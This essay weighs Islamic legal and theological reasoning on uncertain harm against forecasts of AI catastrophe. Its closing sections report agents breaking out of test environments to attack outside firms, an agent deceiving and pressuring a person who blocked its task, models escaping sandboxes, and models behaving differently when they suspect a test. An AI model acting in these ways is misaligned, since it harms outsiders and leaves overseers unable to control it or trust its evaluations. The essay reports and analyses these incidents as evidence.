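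Ibn Abd al-Salam's longer book of maxims, *Qawa'id al-Ahkam*, also rules that no passenger may be thrown off a sinking ship to save the others, because all are equally protected. But it requires them to throw the cargo overboard, and then the animals if that is not enough. The ruling changes with what the passengers would have to sacrifice, even though the danger and its likelihood stay the same.

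This is why the captives case sets such a high bar. The remedy is to kill innocent people, one of the acts Islamic law most firmly prohibits. Ibn Abd al-Salam's short book has a similar ruling on threats. A man threatened with death may pronounce words of unbelief, as long as he doesn't mean them, and he must consume an orphan's property if ordered to. But he may not kill another person. If he can't defend himself, he must accept death, however certain he is that the threat is real.

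Al-Ghazali relaxed one of his conditions slightly, from certainty to near-certainty, when the danger threatened to destroy a whole community. He knew that other Shafi'is hesitated to allow shooting in the case of the captives because an enemy's victory is never more than likely. He replied that he allowed it on certainty or on a belief close to certainty, and that when such a belief concerns everyone and the danger is immense, individual people count for little beside it.

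Al-Ghazali was less strict elsewhere. Hassan lists another of his examples of a universal benefit, the execution of a man who spreads heresy. In that case, preponderant belief that the man does harm is enough once the harm has become general. Perhaps al-Ghazali thought that such a man, unlike the captives, had forfeited protection by his own conduct. Hassan also notes that in an earlier book, *Shifa' al-Ghalil*, al-Ghazali accepted some benefits that were not universal.

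Fakhr al-Din al-Razi later dropped all three conditions, according to Al-Najran's *The condition of interest between amplitude and narrowness* (2023). Al-Razi argued that we know for certain that the law favours a benefit that outweighs the accompanying harm. If we have a preponderant belief that a measure has such a benefit, we therefore have a preponderant belief that the law favours it, and we must act on that belief. One of his commentators, Ibn al-Tilimsani, objected that this relied far too much on reason. We can know by reason that theft is harmful and needs a deterrent, he argued, but not that the deterrent should be amputation or how much of the hand to cut off.

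Ibn Qudama was even more cautious than al-Ghazali. He held that a necessary benefit cannot support a ruling without a text behind it, because God is not known to protect life by every possible means. The law does not authorise every measure that would save lives.

### Three thresholds

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing rulings with different effects. A feared harm can excuse someone from a duty, make a permitted act forbidden, or justify breaking a firm prohibition.

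| Effect of the feared harm | Likelihood that jurists ask for | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Excuses someone from a duty | Even odds if safety is a condition of the duty; otherwise preponderant belief | The sea voyage; the woman with a fever |
| Makes a permitted act forbidden | Usually preponderant belief; for some jurists, frequent harm or even odds of death | Grapes sold to a winemaker; credit sales; the Shafi'i ban on sailing |
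| Justifies breaking a firm prohibition | Certainty or close to it for al-Ghazali; preponderant belief for al-Razi | The captives |

The order makes sense given what happens when the prediction is wrong. A pilgrim who stays home because of a storm that never comes can go next year. A jurist who forbids a harmless trade takes away people's living, and he may never discover his mistake. A commander who shoots the captives and then learns that the enemy was about to retreat has killed innocent people needlessly.

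Jurists therefore seem to require more proof when acting on a fear would itself cause grave harm. There is less evidence that they accept weaker proof when the feared harm is grave, although the Shafi'i ban on sailing and Abdul Majid's account both suggest that they do.

This also means that a standard from one row can't simply be moved to another. Someone who cites al-Ghazali to object to a ban on a new technology because its dangers are not certain is applying the standard for killing captives to a much milder measure. Forbidding a company to train an AI model belongs in the second row, while blowing up its offices with the staff inside would belong in the third. The sea voyage is a limited precedent too, because most of the schools that excused the pilgrim at even odds were ruling on his duty to God, not ordering the port closed.

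### What expected loss would imply

None of these jurists turned the comparison into a formula. The modern reconstruction below shows how a threshold would look if it fell steadily as the harm grew.

Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose that an act brings a benefit *B* unless it causes a loss *L*, and that the probability of the loss is *p*. The benefit then arrives with probability 1 − *p*. On average, the act does more harm than good when

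*pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*

Adding *pB* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *L*) > *B*, so expected loss forbids the act when

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*)

| Size of the loss compared with the benefit | The act is forbidden when the probability of loss exceeds |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 80% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 3 times | 25% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 99 times | 1% |
| 999,999 times | 1 in a million |

On the permissive reading of preponderant belief as anything above 50%, the fixed threshold is correct when the possible harm and benefit are equal, but wrong when they differ. Suppose a treatment for a village's water will save 10 lives if it works and kill 990 people if it fails. The loss is 99 times the benefit, so the treatment does more harm than good on average once the chance of failure exceeds 1%. If engineers put that chance at 20%, a jurist who requires preponderant belief in the harm before forbidding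 the treatment will permit it, because failure is unlikely. Yet on average it would save 8 lives (80% of 10) and kill 198 people (20% of 990).

The formula can also be more permissive than a standard of preponderant belief. If the possible loss is a quarter of the benefit, the act remains worthwhile until the loss is more than 80% likely. This result resembles Ibn al-Qayyim's view on telling the truth to a tyrant.

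Ibn Abd al-Salam's writing partly fits this approach. He counted a thousand deaths as a thousand sins, which is how the formula treats them, and he wanted the benefit and the harm weighed against each other. But he also wrote that most benefits and harms can't be measured exactly. Nobody can specify, for example, how much thirst, or how slow a recovery, entitles a sick person to use earth in place of water. He ranked lives above property without saying how much property a life is worth, so the formula works best when both sides are the same kind of thing, such as lives saved and lives lost.

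This calculation does not work for worship. A threshold of 50% for the sea voyage would mean that the pilgrimage was worth exactly as much to the pilgrim as his life. Ibn Abd al-Salam held that no ratio exists between the benefits of this world and those of the next, because those of the next are better and last forever. If he was right, no number can be given for *B*. If *B* were infinite, the pilgrim would have to sail into any storm, which no school required.

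The formula doesn't describe al-Ghazali's rulings either. Suppose that ten people are on the sinking boat, and that throwing one overboard would certainly save the other nine. The expected loss from doing nothing is ten lives multiplied by the probability that the boat sinks, so minimising expected loss favours throwing someone overboard once that probability passes 10%. Al-Ghazali forbade it even if the boat was certain to sink. In the case of the captives, suppose there are 100 of them and that a victorious enemy would kill a million people, including the captives. Minimising expected loss would let the defenders shoot if the chance of defeat were above 0.01%, but al-Ghazali wanted near-certainty. A jurist who found the formula attractive could use it to decide whether to forbid a permitted act, but he would need another rule to stop it from allowing murder.

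Very large losses create a further difficulty, because the threshold falls towards zero as *L* grows. If somebody alleges a loss a billion times greater than the benefit, a probability of about one in a billion is enough to forbid the act, and nobody can tell from experience whether a danger has that probability or one a thousand times smaller. An opponent could therefore block any project by alleging a large enough loss.

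Requiring an indicator is a reasonable defence against this. A jurist could accept a lower likelihood for a graver harm and still disregard any probability that has no evidence behind it. The engineer who found cracks in the rock beneath a planned dam would then have a stronger case if 10,000 people lived below it than if ten did. A neighbour who had only dreamed of a flood would have no case, however many people lived there. Some theologians went further and argued that reason obliges people to avert even a possible harm.

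## The argument that even a possible harm must be averted

The theologians who argued this way were the Mu'tazilis, a rationalist school that began in Iraq in the 8th century, and the Twelvers, the largest branch of Shi'i Islam. They wanted to show that someone who has never thought about God has a duty to start, so they needed a reason that would bind a person who did not yet accept any scripture.

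Farzipoorean explains in *An Examination of the Principle of Rational Goodness and Badness* that both groups believed acts are good or bad in themselves. On this view, reason could impose duties before any prophet arrived. The Ash'aris, al-Ghazali's theological school, denied this and held that only revelation creates duties.

### From fear to inquiry

Al-Miqdad al-Suyuri, a Twelver theologian who died in 1423, gives a compact version in his commentary on a creed by al-Allama al-Hilli. People disagree about God, he observes, and the disagreement makes a person afraid. Fear is a mental pain that the person can remove, so reason obliges him to remove it. Spelled out, the argument runs:

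1. A person hears some people warn of a God who punishes and others deny it.
2. He can't rule out that the warning is true, so he fears harm.
3. Reason obliges a person to avert a harm he fears, if he is able to.
4. Only inquiry will tell him whether the danger is real and how to escape it.
5. He is therefore obliged to inquire.

Most of the dispute is about step 3. The Mu'tazili judge Abd al-Jabbar (d. 1025) applied it to harms that a person knows of or believes likely. Twelver writers came to state it more broadly, as a duty to avert "possible harm" (*al-darar al-muhtamal*).

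The argument's conclusion is a duty to investigate. It does not by itself require anyone to pray or fast, though its proponents were confident about what an honest inquirer would find. They also thought he had to reach knowledge, not just a likely belief, because an informant may lie and an indicator may mislead. Ash'aris objected that the Prophet and his companions had accepted the faith of ordinary people who could not prove what they believed.

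Al-Ghazali rejected the rational duty but accepted the prudence behind it. He imagined a man who is told that a lion is behind him and that he will see it if he turns round. The man replies that he won't turn until he knows the speaker is truthful, which he can't know until he turns. Al-Ghazali thought this foolish, since the lion will eat him whether or not he has finished reasoning. In *al-Mustasfa* he wrote that a person recognises the safe path through reason and is then urged along it by his own nature, and he saw no need for a separate duty imposed by reason.

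### Al-Ghazali's wager

Al-Ghazali makes the fullest appeal to prudence in the book on repentance in *Revival of Religious Learnings*, where he addresses people who doubt the afterlife. He first asks whether they think it as impossible as a man being in two places at once. He then asks those who only doubt it what they would do if a stranger told them their food was poisoned. They would leave the food, even though the stranger might be lying, because hunger is easier to bear than death.

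Elsewhere in the same work, al-Ghazali answers unbelievers who say that this world is cash and the next is credit, and that nobody should exchange a certain good for a doubtful one. He replies that cash is better than credit only when the amounts are equal. The same unbeliever will pay one coin today to receive ten later. Merchants accept the certain hardships of a sea voyage for a profit that may never come, and patients take bitter medicine without knowing whether it will cure them.

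He attributes a short form of the argument to the caliph Ali, who told a doubter that if the doubter was right, both of them would be safe, but if Ali was right, only Ali would be. The Arabic text also attributes two lines of verse to Abu al-Ala al-Ma'arri, a Syrian poet who died in 1057, in which an astrologer and a physician say that the dead will not rise. The speaker answers that he loses nothing if they are right, but they lose if he is right. The mystic Ibn Arabi quotes a version of the same couplet in *The Meccan Revelations*, in a discussion of bodily resurrection. Al-Ma'arri had a reputation for religious scepticism, which suits the verses, because a person can accept their reasoning without being sure of the resurrection.

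| | There is an afterlife | There is no afterlife |
|---|---|---|
| He lives as religion requires | Endless happiness | He has given up some pleasures |
| He ignores religion | Endless punishment | He has kept those pleasures |

Ali's remark and the couplet leave out the pleasures in the right-hand column. Al-Ghazali admits that believers give something up when they fast and give alms, so he has to compare the size of the losses. If religious practice required no sacrifice, the believer could never end up worse off than the unbeliever, and anyone who gave the afterlife any chance at all should choose belief.

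Al-Ghazali says that a life of a hundred years is not even one part in ten million of the life to come. If the ratio were exactly ten million to one, the expected-loss formula would favour religion whenever its chance of being true exceeded about one in ten million. A doubter could reply that he thinks the chance is lower than that. Al-Ghazali avoids this reply by making the punishment endless. In the Arabic text he asks the reader to imagine a world filled with millet and a bird that takes away one grain every million years. The millet would eventually run out, but eternity would be no shorter. If the loss is endless, no positive probability is low enough to make the pleasures of one lifetime worth the risk, so he and the doubter don't have to agree on a figure.

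In the comparison with food, somebody has given a warning. Even a stranger's warning is some evidence, so he is not asking anyone to act on bare possibility. He thinks the evidence for the afterlife is much better, because the warnings come from prophets supported by miracles, and he compares the prophets to physicians who agree on a prescription.

In *Pragmatic Arguments in the Qur'ān for Belief* (2011), the economist M. Shahid Alam finds the same reasoning in the Quran. He cites verse 41:52, where those who reject the revelation are asked what will happen if it really is from God. He compares it to Pascal's wager, the 17th-century argument that a person who can't decide by reason whether God exists should bet that he does. Drawing on the philosopher William James, Alam adds that a wager has force only if the person thinks each option might be true, can't avoid choosing, and has something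 momentous at stake. A pagan who was certain that nobody would rise from the dead therefore had no reason to accept the wager.

Not all Muslims have read the verse as a wager on belief. According to Alam, the Pakistani scholar Maududi agreed that unbelievers were taking a foolish risk, but read the verse only as a call for them to stop keeping other people from the Quran on the basis of a guess. Alam also points out that more of these passages threaten punishment in this life, such as a sandstorm or the earth swallowing people up, than in the next. But God sends these punishments and a prophet announces them, so the passages are not much help in reasoning about accidents.

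### Ansari and punishment without notice

The duty to avert possible harm created a problem once Twelver jurists brought it into legal theory. Suppose a jurist has searched the texts and can't establish whether God forbids smoking tobacco. If God does, a smoker might be punished after death. The smoker could avert this possible harm by giving up tobacco, so the duty would require it. By the same reasoning, people would have to give up everything that might be forbidden.

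The Akhbaris, a Twelver school that relied heavily on reports from the imams, did require precaution in such cases. Their opponents, the Usulis, who eventually prevailed, replied that it is wrong to punish a person for breaking a rule that nobody has made known. Amin and Nazari Tavakkoli, in *Critical Analysis of Citing "Self-Evidence" for the Rational Principle of Immunity*, call this principle the most important evidence for the rational presumption that people are free of unproven duties, though they critically examine the claim that it is self-evident. Ibrahim and Aziz (2023), in *The consequences of the theory of ugliness of punishment without a statement*, count it among the important theories that jurists use to derive rulings. Others, including Dekami (2024) in *The necessity of religion*, look for support in scripture. Jurists usually cite Quran 17:15, in which God says that he does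 not punish until he has sent a messenger.

Both principles are said to rest on reason, yet they seem to lead to opposite conclusions about the smoker. An Akhbari could add that the duty to avert possible harm is itself a form of notice, because the smoker knows through reason that he should be careful and so can't complain of punishment without warning.

Murtada Ansari, the leading Usuli of the 19th century, answered this in *Fara'id al-Usul*. He argued that a general instruction to be careful can't serve as notice that tobacco in particular is forbidden. More importantly, the duty to avert possible punishment applies only where punishment is possible. If reason already excludes punishment without notice, the smoker can't be punished, so the duty doesn't apply to him.

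In Ansari's view, the duty still applies when a person knows that something is prohibited but not which thing. If one of two cups contains wine and he can't tell which, he has still had notice that he must not drink wine. He could be punished for drinking from either cup, so he must leave both.

Ansari then considered harms other than punishment. A lack of notice does not prevent these, since poison kills people who have never heard of it. He therefore accepted that a worldly harm could remain possible when punishment was not. But he classed doubt about such a harm as doubt about a fact, and even the Akhbaris did not demand precaution in doubts of fact. He concluded that either people have no duty to avert every possible worldly harm, or God has permitted them to take the risk.

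His successor Muhammad Kazim Khurasani (d. 1911) wrote more bluntly in *Kifayat al-Usul* that neither reason nor the law obliges people to avert every worldly harm that is certain, let alone one that is only possible, because people can reasonably accept some harm for some purpose. A labourer who knows that his work will ruin his back, for example, isn't acting against reason by going to work.

### Al-Sadr on duties that may not exist

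The Iraqi jurist Muhammad Baqir al-Sadr (d. 1980) thought the Usulis started from a mistaken premise. He set out his alternative, the "right of obedience", in works including his textbook *Durus fi Ilm al-Usul*.

Usulis often reasoned that because an employer can't fairly punish a worker for ignoring an instruction that never reached him, God would not do so either. Al-Sadr replied that this confuses human authority with God's. An employer's authority comes from custom or agreement, which also limits it. God has authority as creator and benefactor, and al-Sadr saw no reason to limit it to commands people are certain of. He held that it also covers commands they think likely or even merely possible. A believer who suspects that God forbids something must therefore avoid it, unless God has given permission to disregard the suspicion.

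Al-Sadr held that God has mostly given this permission. In a well-known hadith, the Prophet lists burdens that God has lifted from his community, including what they do not know. So al-Sadr would usually let the smoker smoke, as Ansari would, but they start from different premises. Ansari holds that reason excludes punishing the smoker, while al-Sadr holds that God has chosen to let him off.

Al-Sadr admitted that he could not prove how far the right of obedience extends. He considered its extent a basic judgement of practical reason, like the judgement that people owe God obedience at all, so he had no argument to offer someone who doesn't share the intuition.

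His account also explicitly separates how likely something is from how important it would be. He thought God gives people rules for acting in doubt because they can't tell which acts serve God's purposes and which defeat them. Some of these rules are based on likelihood, such as the rule that people may rely on a trustworthy informant. Others are based on importance. A pharmacist who leaves an assistant in charge of the medicines could make either kind of rule. He might tell the assistant to trust the labels because they are usually right, or to throw away every unlabeled bottle, although most are harmless, because one of them may be poison.

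This comes close to requiring less proof for graver harms. But al-Sadr was explaining how God ranks interests when making rules for people who are uncertain, and he did not invite jurists to do that ranking themselves whenever they feared a disaster.

### Worldly harms in Twelver rulings

Ansari and Khurasani therefore refused to turn the duty into a general rule about worldly danger, and al-Sadr's version concerns what people owe to God. Some rulings on particular questions are more cautious. Muhammad Kazim Yazdi (d. 1919), whose manual *al-Urwa al-Wuthqa* became a standard text for later Twelver jurists, does not let a sick person fast if he is certain that fasting will harm him, believes it likely, or sees a possibility strong enough to make him afraid. A patient with a 20% chance of serious injury could meet that last condition, whereas the rules that applied to the woman with a fever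 required preponderant belief.

Jurists are also stricter about killing. A hunter who sees a shape in the trees and can't tell whether it is a deer or a man is not allowed to shoot, even though he could usually presume an act is permitted when the facts are in doubt. The possible death matters more than the loss of the meat. But the hunter would be the killer, and he only has to give up a deer to avoid the danger.

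A separate Twelver rule about harm requires more proof. WikiShia's *Rule of No Harm* traces it to the hadith behind the maxim of no harm and no reciprocating harm. Ansari took the hadith to mean that God has not legislated rulings that cause harm, so an ordinary duty does not apply when carrying it out would injure someone. In a Persian article on the conditions for applying the rule, Jafarzadeh, Arabian and Ghahari (2025) find that most Twelver jurists from Ansari to Khomeini required actual harm, not just possible harm.

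A similar question arises about the duty to urge others to do right and stop doing wrong. Most Twelver jurists suspend this duty when carrying it out would lead to harm. Mohseni Dehkalani, Izadifard and Montazeri (2017) dispute this view in a Persian article on whether safety is a condition of the duty. If they are right, even a well-founded fear of harm would not always excuse a person from speaking up.

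Twelver jurists have other ways to stop an act because of what it leads to. *Sad al-Dharāʾiʿ*, a 2025 conference paper on causal reasoning in Shi'i legal theory, takes its title from the Arabic name for the doctrine of blocking the means. It describes how Shi'i jurists reached similar results without adopting that doctrine, through precaution and the ban on helping someone to sin. A jurist who used the ban would still need to show a connection between the act and the sin.

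### When the opposite act may also be dangerous

Al-Ghazali himself made one of the best objections to the theologians' argument. Mu'tazilis held that reason obliges people to thank God, partly because he might punish the ungrateful. In *al-Mustasfa*, al-Ghazali replied that God might equally punish the grateful. Someone who wears out their body in worship that God has not yet asked for, he argued, is using God's property without permission. Their thanks might also insult God, as a beggar would insult a great king by praising him in public for a crumb he had given.

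If both choices might lead to endless punishment, the size of the punishment can't help a person choose between them. An endless loss multiplied by any probability above zero, however small, gives an endless expected loss, so the person can only compare how likely the two punishments are.

A Mu'tazili can answer that the possibilities are not evenly matched, because prophets have warned people against ingratitude and none has warned them against gratitude. That seems a good reply, but it relies on evidence about which danger is more credible. Al-Ghazali can give the same reply when somebody turns his objection against his own wager, since he cites prophets and miracles in its support, so both arguments need more than the mere possibility of harm.

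Worldly precautions raise a milder form of the same problem, as with the new medicine that might poison people or cure them. Khurasani discussed a related case in law, where an act is either obligatory or forbidden but nobody can tell which. He allowed a free choice unless one side was important enough to take priority. He refused to always give priority to the possible prohibition, because some duties matter more than some prohibitions. Opposite possibilities therefore cancel out only when they are about equally strong and serious.

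### Whether the duty would forbid nearly everything

If a person had to avert every possible harm, he would have no permissible way to spend the day, since he could choke on breakfast, meet a robber on the way to work, or stay at home and have the roof fall in. Jurists who give no weight to imagined harm would add that somebody can always think of another danger.

Khurasani replied that the duty does not cover all worldly harms. Yazdi's ruling on fasting suggests a less drastic limit, because it counts only possibilities that cause fear, and healthy people don't usually fear that eating breakfast will harm them. Fear alone is a poor test, though, so a jurist could ask instead whether a sensible person who knew the facts would be afraid. That test would again require an indicator.

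How much a person must give up to take the precaution also matters. The theologians asked a person to spend some time inquiring, and al-Ghazali's diner gives up one meal. Neither case shows that people must give up a livelihood or a cure to avoid an equally likely danger.

Al-Sadr also answered that God has lifted most possible duties. This answer doesn't extend to physical dangers, because God's permission can free a person from blame for drinking from an unlabelled bottle but doesn't make any poison in it harmless.

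### From the afterlife to this world

The wager depends on the punishment being endless, and no worldly disaster is. Even the death of everyone alive would be a finite loss, at least if the jurist counts only lives in this world. A finite loss can be too unlikely to justify a burdensome precaution, so likelihood matters again.

The two cases also differ in who bears the loss. Al-Ghazali asks a doubter to give up some of his own pleasures for his own safety. A jurist who forbids a trade because he fears harm imposes the loss on other people, who may assess the danger differently.

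A defender of the argument can reply that al-Ghazali reasoned from this world to the next. He began with poisoned food, bitter medicine and merchants at sea because he expected even an unbeliever to agree that sensible people act on uncertain dangers. If sensible people don't do this, his examples fail and the wager loses much of its support. So anyone persuaded by the wager has already accepted that a credible warning of a grave worldly harm can deserve a response even when the harm is less likely than not.

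The diner, however, only leaves the plate alone. He doesn't close the kitchen on the word of a stranger who may be lying, though he would be wise to find out what the stranger saw and have somebody test the food. The theologians also concluded that there was a duty to inquire. That duty extends to worldly dangers more easily than a duty to abstain, because an inquiry is usually less burdensome than a prohibition and can show whether a prohibition is needed.

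## What evidence there is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so a jurist would have to rely on testimony from people who build or study the systems, and on indicators in what the systems have already done. Both kinds of evidence go out of date quickly. An estimate from 2022, or a test of last year's model, may reveal little about the systems that companies are training now.

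### Damage, loss of control and extinction

Warnings about AI often combine claims that need different evidence. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can do serious damage and have already done some. People might also permanently lose control of such systems, or the systems might kill everyone. Evidence for a lesser harm is not automatically evidence for a greater one. For example, when agents break into a company's computers, somebody can normally still switch them off.

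Some of the most discussed estimates of late 2026 came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an "AI takeover" within three years. In his definition, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells 2026), AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, as people do now, and anyone trying to stop them would have as little chance as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon afterwards, but his definition doesn't require any deaths, so his takeover estimates are not estimates of the risk of extinction.

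AI insiders often use "p(doom)" as shorthand for the probability of doom. According to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), some use it to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Two researchers who both say 10% may therefore expect quite different outcomes.

### What experts and forecasters estimate

Christiano also told the Toronto audience that he saw meaningful risks within six to twelve months (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He gave numbers a few days later in an interview, which Patel published in full (2026, *Paul Christiano*). He said AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost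 everything, within a year if development did not slow. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (EconoTimes 2026) reports that he put the chance of takeover within three years at nearly 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps.

These figures depend on what developers do. The one in three applies only if companies don't slow down, while the 10% seems to allow for the chance that they will. Dividing the 10% by the one in three therefore doesn't show that superintelligence would take over about 30% of the time.

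Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, at Anthropic, a leading AI company. When his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could end humanity, Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes his post but restates the deadline as 2030, which makes the forecast considerably more alarming.

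Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. This is consistent with the forecast, which is mainly about models that nobody has built yet.

Other estimates cover almost the whole range. Scribner lists Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at 10 to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10 to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy says 99.99%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton told an interviewer in August that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess from gut feeling. A month later he said a 10% risk of extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's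 human extinction warning* (2026).

Surveys depend less on one person's temperament than individual estimates do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, held over three rounds in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could revise their ratings. They estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause catastrophic harm by late 2030. Assuming companies and governments took no new measures, the experts' average estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons, and 21% for people using AI in weapons and cyberattacks. With cost-effective precautions, both figures fell to 12%. The figure for misalignment, in which AI pursues goals that people did not intend, fell by eight points to 9%.

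In this survey, "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A wave of cyberattacks that cost $150 billion would qualify even if it killed nobody and caused no permanent loss of control. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have concentrated on financial harm because it is easier to quantify, so nobody can tell how much of the 21.5% is about deaths. They also warn that the figures summarise the experts' beliefs, not real-world frequencies.

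Estimates are much lower when the definition of catastrophe is stricter. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with those of forecasting tournaments, including one that used a threshold of 800 million deaths and produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35% for 2030. In the best-known tournament, held in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and forecasters about threats to humanity. Shendruk reports that individual estimates of extinction by AI before 2100 ranged from 0 to about 75%. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the participants had seen none of today's models.

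| Who made the estimate | When | Harm | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover, if companies take no proactive steps | Three years | Nearly 50% |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Death of all humans | A decade | Above 10% |
| The experts in Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar, from dangerous capabilities | To late 2030 | 21.5%, or 12% with precautions |
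| The 2022 tournament | 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | To 2100 | 4.75% in the group with the highest median |

A newer survey of AI researchers, described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), found that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This view about policy can't be turned into a probability of catastrophe, because one researcher might want a slowdown over a 2% risk of extinction and another over unemployment.

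### How reliable the witnesses are

Jurists usually want an expert to be competent and trustworthy. Competence is hard to establish here because nobody has a record of predicting human extinction. Forecasts of AI progress can be checked, however, and *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), by the writer Benjamin Todd, scores 18 months of them. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion by July.

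This record supports the experts and company leaders on how soon very powerful systems will exist, but it doesn't test their views on whether people could control such systems. Todd's results weaken any low estimate of the chance of catastrophe that relied on slow progress. But a superforecaster who thought even very powerful AI would be controllable has no reason to change that opinion because the AI arrived early.

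The witnesses also have commercial interests. Critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour established companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The accusation is plausible. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its earlier warnings that AI could threaten humanity's existence evidently didn't put investors off.

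Some witnesses have nevertheless spoken against their own interests. Coxon explained in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before he would have gained ownership of his shares. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, wants AI companies, including OpenAI, to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft. He says he speaks as a private citizen. CNA's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition in July asking the US government to help slow the release of the most advanced models. Critics could answer that a slowdown imposed on everyone would benefit the companies already ahead.

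Coxon's sacrifice is harder to explain away and is good evidence that he was sincere. It is weaker evidence that he was right, since people have also given away their savings expecting a doomsday that never came.

The witnesses also know one another. Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI and wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016, and Hubinger and Coxon worked at the same company. If they learned their assumptions from each other, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers. They also don't speak for the whole field. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) counts the view that mass extinction has a moderate probability among the most extreme views of the risk.

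Christiano, at least, has changed his mind rather than repeated an old opinion. Semafor describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. Among Christiano's reasons for the change, Constantin mentions the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. Outsiders can check those results, but the results show only what the systems can do, not whether the systems would turn against people.

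### Incidents and test results

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments.

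The break-in proves that AI agents can attack outsiders without anyone intending it. It is more limited as evidence about loss of control. Hundreds of agents cooperated in something their developers had not wanted, and the barriers around them failed. But METR concluded that most of them seemed to be trying to get information about how the test was scored, which is very different from trying to gain power. Someone who fears a takeover could reply that the narrow aim is the worrying part, because if agents will attack another company to learn about a test, more capable agents might do much greater harm for equally trivial reasons.

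In Toronto, Christiano described another case, from an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Field reports that an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude deceived a person who was blocking its task, invented an ally to pressure that person, and tried to hide what it had done. This is relevant evidence because an AI system that people could not control would probably need to deceive them at some point. However, the case involves only one agent with one task, and the evaluators discovered what it had done.

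Later tests are more encouraging. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from it as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes tests in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model, after testers had deliberately weakened its barriers. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for an earlier model, Mythos 5.

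Whether 3.1% is a low rate depends on what one counts, as it did with the passers-by and the well. An agent that met 100 independent situations like those in the test would have about a 96% chance of reaching outside at least once. The rate in ordinary use should be lower, because most real tasks probably offer fewer openings than a deliberately weakened sandbox, but companies run agents on a great many tasks.

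Models can also detect that they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 wrote more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano's warning that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for. The percentages alone therefore can't show whether the fall from 39% to 3.1% means that Anthropic has made its models safer or that the models have become better at recognising when to behave well.

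No test has shown that an existing model could take over. Scribner cites the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which found that current systems could not cause a loss of human control, although the report came out some months before the attack on Hugging Face. Scribner writes that AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown before it could cause such a loss.

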